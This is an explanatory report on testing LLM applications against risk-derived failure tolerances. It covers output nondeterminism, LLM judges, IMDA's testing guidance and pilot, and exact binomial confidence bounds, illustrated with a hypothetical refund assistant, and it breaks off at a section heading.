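# Testing LLM outputs against risk-based tolerances with LLM judges and human validation

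## Why LLM outputs cannot be tested against one expected answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, one small piece at a time, what could come next. Companies build LLMs into products that answer customers, summarise records and write code, and someone has to test these products before release. Testers check ordinary software by running it on a known input and comparing the result with the correct one. This method does not work for an LLM because it can answer the same question differently each time, and many different answers can be correct.

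Testers instead write criteria that an acceptable output must meet, whatever its wording, and count any output that breaks one as a failure. They also set a tolerance, the highest failure rate the organisation will accept given the harm a failure would do. A second language model then grades a sample of outputs, and people check its grading.

### The ordinary test, and a refund assistant that breaks it

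A hypothetical online shop, whose figures are all invented, gives customers 30 days from delivery to request a refund. A programmer writes a function that takes the delivery date and returns the last day for a request. The test calls the function with 15 May and passes only if it returns 14 June. One run is enough because the same code returns the same date each time it is given the same input.

The shop now gives its customers an LLM refund assistant. The assistant receives the customer's message and the text of the refund policy. It can look up that customer's order and open a refund request, but it is not allowed to pay out money. On 5 June, a customer writes that her headphones arrived on 15 May and asks whether she can still return them. The tester's expected answer is "Yes. You can ask for a refund within 30 days of delivery, so you have nine days left."

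On one run the assistant produces the expected answer word for word. On the next it produces "It isn't too late. Send us the request by 14 June and we will refund the headphones in full." This is also correct, but it fails the equality check. On a third run it produces "Yes. You can ask for a refund within 60 days of delivery, so you have 39 days left." This is wrong, and a customer who believed it and waited until July would lose her money, but the equality check gives it the same result as the correct second answer.

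Loosening the check to a similarity score makes the test worse, because the wrong answer would score higher than the correct one. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. The wrong answer has 18 words, and 16 of them match the expected answer in the same positions. The correct answer about 14 June shares only the word "refund" with the expected answer.

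An LLM can give different answers to the same question, and more than one answer can be right. These are separate problems, though people often confuse them. Software testers call the second the test oracle problem, where an "oracle" is whatever a tester uses to decide if the observed behaviour is correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in LLM-based agents (models that act through tools) as "distributional rather than point-valued". Acceptability may even depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead need different answers. The paper treats run-to-run variation as a separate problem and compares it to flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next although the program hasn't changed.

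Suppose the shop's engineers make the assistant perfectly repeatable. The test is no longer flaky. The assistant may now give the 60-day answer every time, or give the 14 June answer and fail the equality check every time. A tester could read each output once, store the good ones and compare later runs with the stored copies. This works until somebody edits the prompt or changes the model. Then the wording changes throughout, and a person has to reread every output.

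Repeatability is still useful because, without it, a tester who sees one changed output after an update can't tell whether the update caused it. But a repeatable output isn't necessarily correct.

### Where the variation comes from

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

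$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Clubic's *Pourquoi une IA ne répond jamais deux fois pareil*, an explainer in French, gives an example in which a model continues "The cat sleeps on the" with 40% for "sofa", 30% for "rug", 20% for "bed" and 10% spread over thousands of other tokens. If those are the probabilities at $T = 1$, halving the temperature squares the ratios between them, and "sofa" rises to about 55%. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens before the draw.

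In practice, the same prompt can give different text even at temperature 0, where the model does not pick words at random. Regression suites, which rerun old tests after every change, depend on the same prompt giving the same text, and so do many set-ups in which one model grades another, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and collaborators, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

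The variation between runs starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for ordinary LLM use, the common explanation that the order changes between runs because the graphics chip's parallel threads may finish in a different order each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still lists thread scheduling among the causes, but multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gives results that match to the last bit.

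Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is at that moment. The routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, a mechanism that *LLM-42* (2026) also describes. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digit of a token's score. This usually has no effect on the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice.

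He's group rewrote the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test load with a smaller model. The technique has since spread to the common open-source serving programs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents it as a setting users can turn on, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang.

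Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface can't make that change. *LLM-Testing*, by the German testing consultancy trendig, describes a small experiment on what such a user can control. One prompt was sent to gpt-4.1-mini 100 times under each of six settings, one call after another so that the experiment's own requests would not share a batch. The seed in the table is a number that fixes the random draws.

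| Setting | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No seed | 27 different answers | 100 |
| Same seed on every call | 30 | 26 |
| New seed on every call | 27 | 100 |

A fixed seed at temperature 1 removes most of the variation, and temperature 0 removes about as much. Neither reduces the number of different answers below about 26 in 100. The exact figure is weakly supported because it comes from one prompt and one model, and nobody outside the provider can confirm that batching causes the remaining variation. But the results fit the distinction in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) between randomness from sampling, which seeds control, and variation from the arithmetic, which only batch-invariant serving addresses.

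Many newer models don't support the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A direct call to OpenAI's interface that includes the setting returns an error. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

Repeating a prompt can change the content of an LLM's answer as well as its wording. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts to fourteen commercial deployments (seven models, each through two routes), five times on each of two days. Each prompt asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a given requirement, and the answer had to include a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Twelve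 of the fourteen deployments changed the label on at least one prompt, and the least consistent did so on 18 of the 70 within a single day. In one case, the same model cited the same document on two runs and reached opposite labels.

Suzuki also ran an open model on a single machine, with eight senders at once, and switched batch invariance on and off. With it on, all 350 outputs matched. With it off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5. Most of the variation was harmless rewording, then, and some of it was a change of verdict. An equality check on the text cannot separate the two. (This is a single-author preprint from a company that built its own repeatable pipeline, and it measures only consistency. Nobody checked which labels were right.)

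Outputs can also vary with the date and with the service used to access the model. In Suzuki's test, one Gemini model gave the same label on all five runs within each day. But on one or two prompts, depending on the service, the label changed from the first day to the second, although the model's name stayed the same. A provider may have changed the model, the hardware or the software around it, and the user cannot tell which. An older Claude model varied its text on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and on 2 through Amazon's. A test record that gives only the model's name therefore omits the date and service, which can affect the results.

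An LLM's output can also vary with the wording of the input. Customers might ask "Can I still return them?" or "is it too late to send these back" to get the same fact, and an LLM may treat the two questions differently even if it answers each one the same way every time. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, has a mode that makes minor changes to a prompt and shows which ones change the response most. It recommends treating responses as draws from a probability distribution wherever small rephrasings produce large differences. A tester who repeats one fixed question therefore learns very little about how the refund assistant will respond to customers who word it differently.

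### What exact rules can still check

Much of an LLM product's output isn't prose, and conventional tests work fine for that part. When the refund assistant opens a refund request, it must produce a structured record with an order number and a reason code. Code can check that the record has the right fields, that the assistant called only the two tools it may use, and that it looked up only this customer's order. Access rights especially should be tested this way, because checking whether the assistant read another customer's file requires no judgement. The shop's server should also block any attempt to read one, whatever the model produces.

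These checks also catch failures that a reader of the answer would miss. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports on 38 evaluation runs of an in-house marketing assistant. Each release had to pass a gate of fixed thresholds, with exact checks on output structure and on which component handled a request. On a sample of 60 cases, an LLM judge agreed with the gate barely more than chance (κ = 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Maiorano attributes the disagreements to slow responses and misrouted requests, which aren't visible in the text. The judge also flagged poor content that the structural checks had passed. One team graded its own product on few cases, so the κ shouldn't be generalized far, but the explanation for it is plausible for any assistant that uses tools.

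Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, have a compact way to say what such a check does. Let $\pi(y)$ be the part of an output $y$ that matters to whatever happens next. Two outputs are equivalent when

$$\pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

and a fixed check accepts $y$ when $\pi(y)$ meets conditions that the tester wrote down beforehand. For the refund assistant, $\pi$ might keep only the deadline. "Nine days left" and "by 14 June" then both reduce to 14 June, and the 60-day answer reduces to 14 July. Acceptable outputs don't have to be equivalent, either. Handing the customer over to a human colleague may also meet the conditions.

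The formula doesn't show how to compute $\pi$, which is the hard part. A line of code can read the deadline if it has its own field, but not if it appears in a paragraph of prose as "Friday week" or "a month after the parcel came". One remedy is to give the model less to do. Mandl and colleagues suggest moving derivations into deterministic rules, so the shop could have the old function calculate the date and the assistant pass it on. The tester would still have to check that the assistant passed it on correctly.

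Property-based and metamorphic tests extend exact checking. Huo and colleagues recommend both as starting points because they check relations that should hold across runs instead of comparing an output with one exact text. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a statement is true of every output. The shop could generate a thousand delivery dates and check that no answer names a deadline more than 30 days after delivery.

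A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks how the output changes. If the tester changes the customer's name or makes the customer angry, the deadline must stay the same. If the delivery shifts by a week, the deadline must shift by a week too. Because none of these checks uses the correct deadline, the tester doesn't need to know it, but an assistant that always adds 60 days instead of 30 passes all three. The property-based test would catch the error, but only because someone wrote the 30-day figure into it.

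The variation described above also affects both kinds of test. An assistant that gets the deadline wrong on 2 runs in 100 has a 98% chance of passing a test that runs it only once. A test therefore needs to measure a failure rate, which can be compared with the tolerance, and estimating that rate requires many graded outputs. People can grade them, but this is slow and costs money.

### The LLM judge

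An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against given criteria. The name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which used strong models such as GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. The paper's MT-Bench benchmark has 80 multi-turn questions, and an LLM judge scores the answers.

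The judge is an ordinary LLM, and the tester decides what goes into its prompt. For the refund assistant, the prompt would include the customer's question, the assistant's answer, the delivery date, today's date, the refund policy, and a rubric (the written criteria for a pass). One criterion might be "Any deadline in the answer must fall exactly 30 days after delivery." The prompt also specifies the reply format, such as "pass" or "fail" with a one-sentence explanation. For the third answer, the judge should return "fail" and explain that the answer gives 60 days instead of the policy's 30.

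If that prompt omits the policy, the judge has little basis for deciding whether the 60-day answer is correct. The answer is polite, clear and grammatical, and many real shops do give 60 days. The judge is itself a language model, so its outputs also vary from run to run.

One of the three main ways testers use judges is single-output grading, where the judge gets one answer and returns a label or a score. Of the three, this is the one that suits testing against a tolerance, because the tester can divide the number of fails by the number of answers.

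In pairwise grading, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This helps a team choose between two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough. The judge may reject one of the two correct answers about the headphones because it prefers the other, and it may pick an answer with a wrong deadline when the other answer's deadline is also wrong.

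Reference-based grading adds a reference answer to the judge's prompt and asks whether the output agrees with it. Like an ordinary test, it uses an expected answer, but the judge compares meaning instead of characters. The judge may also need context to do this. If the tester's reference gives the time remaining as "nine days left" and the assistant's answer is "14 June", the judge needs the date of the conversation to recognize that they agree.

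## How tolerances are set from risk: guidance documents and reports from practice

The tester compares the failure rate from the judge's verdicts with a tolerance that someone must choose beforehand. The natural starting point for that choice is the harm a failure causes.

### From the harm of one failure to a percentage

An organisation can derive a tolerance by naming the failure, estimating the harm of one occurrence, multiplying that by exposure (the number of chances the system has to fail in a given period), and comparing the total with the harm it is willing to accept.

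Take the online shop's refund assistant, again with invented figures. It gives 100,000 answers a month, and the failure is a wrong statement of the refund terms. Most customers who read a wrong deadline send their goods back in time anyway. One in five loses a refund worth $100 on average, so the shop puts the harm of one wrong answer at $20. Its managers decide that they can bear $100,000 a month. If $N$ is the number of answers, $h$ the harm of one failure and $B$ the bearable total, a failure rate $p$ costs $Nph$ a month. The tolerance is the rate at which that cost reaches $B$:

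$$\alpha = \frac{B}{N h} = \frac{100{,}000}{100{,}000 \times 20} = 0.05$$

The shop can tolerate 5% wrong answers, or 5,000 a month.

If traffic doubles before Christmas, the tolerance falls to 2.5%, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The tolerance also depends on which answers are counted. If only 40,000 of the 100,000 answers concern refunds, the same budget allows 12.5% of refund answers to be wrong, and a tester who samples only refund questions has to use that figure. Other failures may draw on the same $100,000. The shop could allow 3% wrong deadlines, which cost $60,000, and 5% wrong statements about return postage at $8 each, which cost the other $40,000.

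Managers can use a sample of outputs to test whether the assistant stays below 5%, but choosing the 5% is a value judgement about how much loss they ought to accept and whose loss to count. If the customer bears the lost refund and the shop counts only the $4 it spends on handling a complaint, the formula gives a tolerance of 25%. That tolerance is indefensible, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the shop has left out the harm to its customers.

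The formula also treats many small losses as equal to one large one, which works badly for severe failures. Suppose the assistant discloses another customer's address and orders. The shop puts the cost of one leak at $100,000 and sets aside a separate $100,000 a month for leaks, so the tolerance is 1 in 100,000. An assistant that exactly meets this tolerance still has a 63% chance of at least one leak in any month. A test of 1,000 answers is also too small to check the rate, because an assistant that leaks ten times too often would complete it without a leak about 90% of the time.

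The shop therefore needs the exact access rule on its server as well as a test. The assistant then has almost nothing to disclose, and testers can concentrate on ways around the rule, such as a delivery note that names the neighbour who took in the parcel.

### Thresholds in Singapore's Starter Kit

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers much of the same material without the arithmetic. The organisation first identifies the relevant risks and sets a threshold for each, then tests the application's outputs and components, and finally assesses the results against the thresholds. Each threshold is a pass mark, so a threshold of 95% acceptable outputs is a tolerance of 5% unacceptable outputs.

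The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts (inputs written to get round the safeguards). To rank them, an organisation can rate severity and likelihood. Severity rises when the users are vulnerable, when the application faces the public, or when it connects to other systems. Likelihood rises when nobody reviews the outputs before they take effect, or when users can type whatever they like. These are sensible factors for estimating harm and exposure, but they produce ratings such as "high" or "medium". The organisation still has to put its own numbers on harm and exposure before it can calculate a tolerance.

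IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. The formula leads to the same conclusion, since harm and exposure differ between applications and a single percentage could be right for two of them only by chance.

For severe or irreversible harms, the kit recommends "hard gates". An application passes a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) for illegal content or self-harm only if it has zero failures. IMDA notes that a pass means the developer has dealt with the known cases in the benchmark, and that the application may still produce such content in rare cases. A hard gate therefore applies to test results, while a tolerance limits the failure rate in use. The shop could apply a hard gate to its tests for data leaks and keep 1 in 100,000 as the tolerance.

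Where there is no obvious absolute limit, IMDA suggests comparing the application with human performance, competing products, the underlying model, an earlier version, or the results of a quick trial. The comparison with human performance is the most closely linked to harm. If the shop's own staff used to give wrong deadlines 4% of the time and the managers accepted it, that is some evidence of the error rate they will tolerate. An earlier version only shows what the engineers achieved last time, and it may have been too bad to release.

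The kit's worked example is Litmus, a testing service that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built for other public bodies. Litmus sends a chatbot 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing responses. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, on the reasoning that most users are benign and no application can resist every creative attack. Even a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

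Every prompt in Litmus is a provocation, so its 95% implies a 5% failure rate under provocation, not in ordinary use. If one customer in 1,000 tries something similar and 5% of those attempts succeed, the failure affects 1 conversation in 20,000. The same score would be much more worrying for a service that attracts attackers.

IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing, partly to stop them from changing the thresholds to suit the results. They can still raise or lower a threshold afterwards if they have evidence and document the change. A new figure for harm, exposure or budget is a reason to change the tolerance, but a disappointing test result is not. For example, if the shop adds a human check that catches half the wrong answers before customers see them, the expected harm of each wrong answer is halved and the tolerance doubles.

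IMDA tells testers to read the failures and break down the results by topic even when an application passes its threshold, because one that is 99% accurate may pass although the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. When this happens, the organisation has usually defined the failure too broadly. "Wrong answer" might include both a misspelt product name and a wrong instruction about a recalled battery, and a single average harm for the category can't represent both.

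The kit advises testers to seek more confidence in their results when the stakes are higher. It recommends covering a wider range of topics and user intentions, repeating tests, and looking at the worst run as well as the average. A team short of resources can run the full set once and repeat only the borderline cases. The kit also suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. That may be enough to cover the topic, but it is too few to show that the failure rate is below a 5% tolerance, because an assistant that fails exactly 5% of the time will pass all 50 prompts about once in 13 attempts.

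IMDA advises using code as the grader (IMDA's term is "evaluator") where a rule can verify the criterion, and an LLM judge where the criterion needs interpretation, although a judge may favour longer answers. A model trained for grading can be more consistent on one quality, such as toxicity, but may do badly on others. IMDA also recommends that human experts check a sample of the automatic verdicts, especially when the stakes are high.

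The harm a tolerance is meant to limit also affects which grader to use. IMDA's open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, grades a benchmark of harmful content with a version of Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, because that version missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives considered. This is the right way to choose a grader when a missed failure does far more harm than a false alarm.

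### A release gate set from past performance

The release gate for Maiorano's marketing assistant combined exact checks with fixed thresholds, which were based mainly on earlier results. Before the study, the assistant completed about 92% to 95% of its test tasks, and Maiorano set the threshold at 80% to leave room for new features and harder tests. Answers that needed a source cited one in 88% to 95% of cases, and that threshold was also 80%. The 15-second limit on response time was tied more directly to users, because people in internal trials gave up when they had to wait longer.

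The gate passed builds that met every threshold, sent those that narrowly missed to a person for a decision, and rejected any that fell below 70% of a target. It passed 36 of 38 runs and rejected the first two, in which only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Both would have passed without the citation threshold.

The record contains much less evidence on whether 80% was the right level. No run after the second came near rejection, and because the assistant was still in internal use, there were no customer losses to compare with the scores. The share of failed tasks could have risen from 6% to 20% and the build would still have passed. If the refund shop copied that threshold, it would accept 20,000 wrong answers a month at a cost of $400,000, four times what its managers said they could bear. Thresholds taken from past performance are good at detecting a collapse, but they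 can't show that the normal level was acceptable because they include no estimate of harm.

Two people also graded the 60 responses that Maiorano gave to the LLM judge, without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases (κ = 0.36), but one agreed with the gate on only 67% (κ = 0.17) and the other on 63% (κ = 0.00). Slow responses probably explain much of the disagreement here too, since they accounted for 16 of the gate's 20 failures. A tolerance for misleading answers has to be compared with a count of misleading answers, because a general "task success" score may measure something else.

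### What testers did in the Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed LLM applications. The participants came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a bank's email generator. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, some only with selected users. Twelve served internal staff, and 12 had a person in the loop.

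Each organisation began by choosing the risks that mattered to it. Inaccuracy was a priority in 15 of the 17 cases, while content safety and breaches of sector or company rules were each a priority in nine. The testers then turned these risks into measurements. For the airport chatbot, one measurement was the share of refused requests that it should have answered. For a recruitment tool, testers compared outcomes by sex and race. The report's table of examples gives a metric for each risk but no pass marks, so the report has much more detail on how risks were chosen than on how tolerances were set.

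Standard benchmarks were of little use for questions about one company's documents. Ten of the 17 cases used simulated scenarios, nine used test data made for the application, and seven used adversarial attacks. Thirteen had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most tests used a few hundred test cases, though two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

LLM judges and human reviewers were about equally common as graders. The report's text lists 14 cases with LLM judges and 13 with human review, but its table reverses these totals. People graded small, specialised tests and also checked the automatic graders. Nine or ten cases used fixed rules (the text and table disagree here too), mostly where the LLM extracted data from documents.

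Participants learned that a well-known metric may measure the wrong thing. One standard measure of a summary gives equal weight to every important claim in the source, but in a colonoscopy report, a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless. "Faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports the answer or that the source doesn't contradict it. If the refund assistant promises payment within five days and the policy doesn't specify timing, the answer is faithful only under the second meaning. The shop has to choose one meaning before it can interpret a faithfulness percentage.

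The tests at Changi General Hospital show how a team can rely less on an LLM judge. The application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations for each patient. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with a doctor's reference answer. It then added two checks that ran as ordinary code. One covered the facts that the LLM had extracted, and the other covered whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the published medical guideline, which works as a decision tree. Unlike a single score for the final text, these checks can show whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied rule.

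The participants also advised using LLM judges with careful prompts and extensive human checking, and budgeting for the experts' time, which teams tend to underestimate. This advice is believable, but it rests on case reports. Nobody tested the same applications with and without human checking of the judge, or followed them to see which method prevented more failures. The organisers did not seek access to the test results, and the testing firms, most of which used their own proprietary platforms, were describing their own work. The pilot is good evidence of what practitioners do and where they get stuck, but it can't show that their tests found the failures that mattered.

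### Who should fix the number, and when

The shop's managers can choose their own tolerance because most of the losses are small and money can repair them. That choice is harder to defend when a system screens job applicants or helps the police. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires such high-risk systems to be tested before they go on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose, but it doesn't set the thresholds. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

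A company could comply with a requirement of this kind by writing down a lenient tolerance early. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a competent authority, rather than the developer, publicly set an acceptable failure probability, δ, before anyone tests the system. The authority would also set the range of input variation that the system must handle, such as rewording or sensor noise. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than δ.

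They argue that δ represents how much harm society will accept, so it can't be found by studying the system. A speed limit similarly allows some risk of accidents in exchange for mobility. Today developers often make that judgement implicitly in their design choices. If the number is published, the people affected can contest it, and an independent tester can repeat the test and get a pass or a fail. Aviation already works this way, with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for critical functions such as flight control.

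Experts took decades to agree on the aviation limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive a number and no existing consensus, so an authority would have to create one.

The technical half of the proposal is weaker for LLMs. It relies on RoMA, a method that makes many small changes to an input, records the model's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to estimate how often that confidence would cross a limit. Levy and Perl report that the fit often fails for language models when the changes imitate typing errors, which voids the formal guarantee. In their main example, an automatic braking system, they set δ at $10^{-9}$ per hour and describe the procedure but don't report a measured failure rate. With the inequality they use for the final bound, certifying a probability that low with 99% confidence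 would take more than $10^{18}$ sampled inputs. These problems don't weaken the case for fixing δ publicly, which would work just as well with another method of measurement.

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at GovTech tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder versions of them. In *Measuring What Matters*, they doubt that anyone can give general guidance on what is "safe enough", arguing that acceptable risk varies too much between organisations, sectors and uses. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful content but can't accept invented technical details, while the priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot. Until industry standards exist, they recommend using the first test results as a baseline, reading the failures to decide whether they are tolerable, and improving from there.

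Goh and colleagues also warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, because the test covers only some attacks and the grader makes mistakes. They add that a system with a poor score may still be fit for release, because measures outside the model, such as a login, may make attacks less likely. In the shop's formula, a login reduces exposure.

The two positions overlap. Levy and Perl ask for a number for each kind of use, not one for all AI, and Goh and colleagues agree that each organisation must define its acceptable risk. They differ on who decides and on whether test results may come before the tolerance is set. GovTech's own experience gives some support to both positions. Litmus, which grew out of the same pilot, now has a default of 95%. This common starting figure turned out to be useful for one government's chatbots, and agencies can still adjust it.

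Setting a tolerance from first results is reasonable when nobody can yet estimate the harm, but, as with Maiorano's gate, the system is then judged against its own current performance. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes that teams write acceptance criteria before they build anything and justify every later change to a threshold, since changing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model. This written commitment offers some protection, and the record-keeping takes little effort, but the paper reports no trial of the method.

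Suppose the refund assistant has a 9% failure rate in its first test, above the 5% tolerance. The shop can improve the assistant, send difficult questions to staff, or add a check that catches wrong deadlines. The managers can also decide to accept a loss of $180,000 a month instead of $100,000, but they should record this as a new decision about acceptable loss, with their reasons.

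## Statistical theory: deciding from a sample whether a tolerance is met

The shop's engineers rework the refund assistant after its 9% result and test it again. They draw 400 customer questions at random, run the assistant once on each, and find 12 wrong answers. The observed failure rate is 3%, which looks safely below the 5% tolerance. But the managers want to know about all 100,000 answers a month, and a different 400 questions would have produced a different count. (Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes. Correcting for a judge's errors takes more mathematics.)

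### The highest failure rate that fits the sample

Let $n$ be the number of outputs, $k$ the number of failures and $p$ the true failure rate. If the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The chance of seeing 12 or fewer failures in 400 outputs falls as the true failure rate $p$ rises. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%, which here is about 4.8%. The bound is below the tolerance, so the assistant passes.

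With 6 failures in 200 outputs, the observed rate is again 3%, but the upper bound is about 5.8%. The sample is consistent with a true rate of either 2% or 5.5%, so it is too small to show whether the tolerance is met.

The 95% means that if the shop drew many samples and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. It doesn't mean that this assistant's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 4.8%.

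Many evaluations use a shortcut based on the normal distribution, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate $\hat p = k/n$:

$$\hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 6 in 200 the shortcut gives 4.98%, so the assistant would pass, although the evidence is insufficient by the exact method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept shortcuts like this for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small, specialised ones. In their tests on small samples, these shortcuts usually underestimated the uncertainty by a wide margin. A tester should use the exact bound, which any statistics package can compute.

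Even the shortcut is better than reporting only a percentage, as many evaluations do. The newsletter article *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas for people who evaluate language models.

### Passing a bad system and rejecting a good one

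The test can pass an assistant whose true failure rate is above the tolerance, or fail to pass one whose rate is below it. The 95% bound limits the chance of the first error to 5%. With 400 outputs, the bound stays under the 5% tolerance only if there are 12 or fewer failures, and the shop's assistant had exactly 12. An assistant with a true failure rate just above 5% would have 12 or fewer failures in about 3.6% of tests.

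Nothing in the bound limits the second error. It depends on how good the assistant really is and on how many outputs the testers grade:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 200 outputs | Chance of passing with 400 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 94% |
| 3% | 28% | 58% |
| 4% | 10% | 19% |

An assistant with a true failure rate of 3% is well within the tolerance, but a test of 400 outputs has only slightly more than a 50% chance of showing this. Raising that chance to about 90% takes roughly 900 outputs. Engineers can also reduce the number of outputs needed by lowering the assistant's failure rate. A team that has to show a rate below 5% will need a very large test if its system fails 4.5% of the time.

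### Three verdicts

A test with only two verdicts has to call the result of 6 in 200 either a pass or a fail, and the evidence supports neither. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Bhardwaj states the rule for pass rates. For failure rates, let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper confidence bounds and $\alpha$ the tolerance:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } U \le \alpha \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } L > \alpha \\ \text{not enough evidence} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

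With 400 outputs, a 5% tolerance and exact one-sided 95% bounds, the shop passes an assistant with up to 12 failures and fails one with 28 or more. A count from 13 to 27 is not enough evidence to decide either way. If the earlier 9% result also came from 400 outputs, there were 36 failures and the lower bound is about 6.7%, so that assistant clearly fails.

In Bhardwaj's example, an agent must succeed on at least 85% of runs. It succeeds on 45 of 50, or 90%, but the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Because that interval includes 85%, the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 90 successes in 100 runs. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

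That last verdict depends on the choice of interval. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, but proves the formal guarantee with the exact interval, whose lower end for 180 in 200 is just below 85%. Both intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The agent would pass under the exact one-sided 95% bound, which allows a 5% chance of error at the lower end only. All three methods are defensible if the tester picks one before seeing the result.

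The rule doesn't cover what to do after an inconclusive verdict. If the verdict comes before a release, the release should wait, because otherwise a company could release anything by testing it very little.

A more common rule is to run the test $N$ times and require a pass rate of at least a threshold $\tau$. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 10 runs and a threshold of 90% for standard scenarios, and 50 runs with no failures for scenarios that involve personal data or access rights. The paper didn't test this rule. An agent that fails 20% of the time, twice what the standard threshold seems to allow, still has a 38% chance of passing, with at most one failure in 10 runs. Fifty runs without a failure are stronger evidence, but are still compatible with a true failure rate well above zero.

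The rule is flawed because it compares the observed rate with the threshold and makes no allowance for chance variation. If the shop passed any assistant with 20 or fewer failures in 400 runs, one with a true failure rate of 6% would pass 23% of the time and cost $120,000 a month. More runs reduce that probability, but an assistant with a rate just above the tolerance will pass about half the time however many runs there are.

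Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model. That is a worst case. The paper's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, and a refund assistant's short answers cost closer to that.

### Why ten runs of one prompt are not ten prompts

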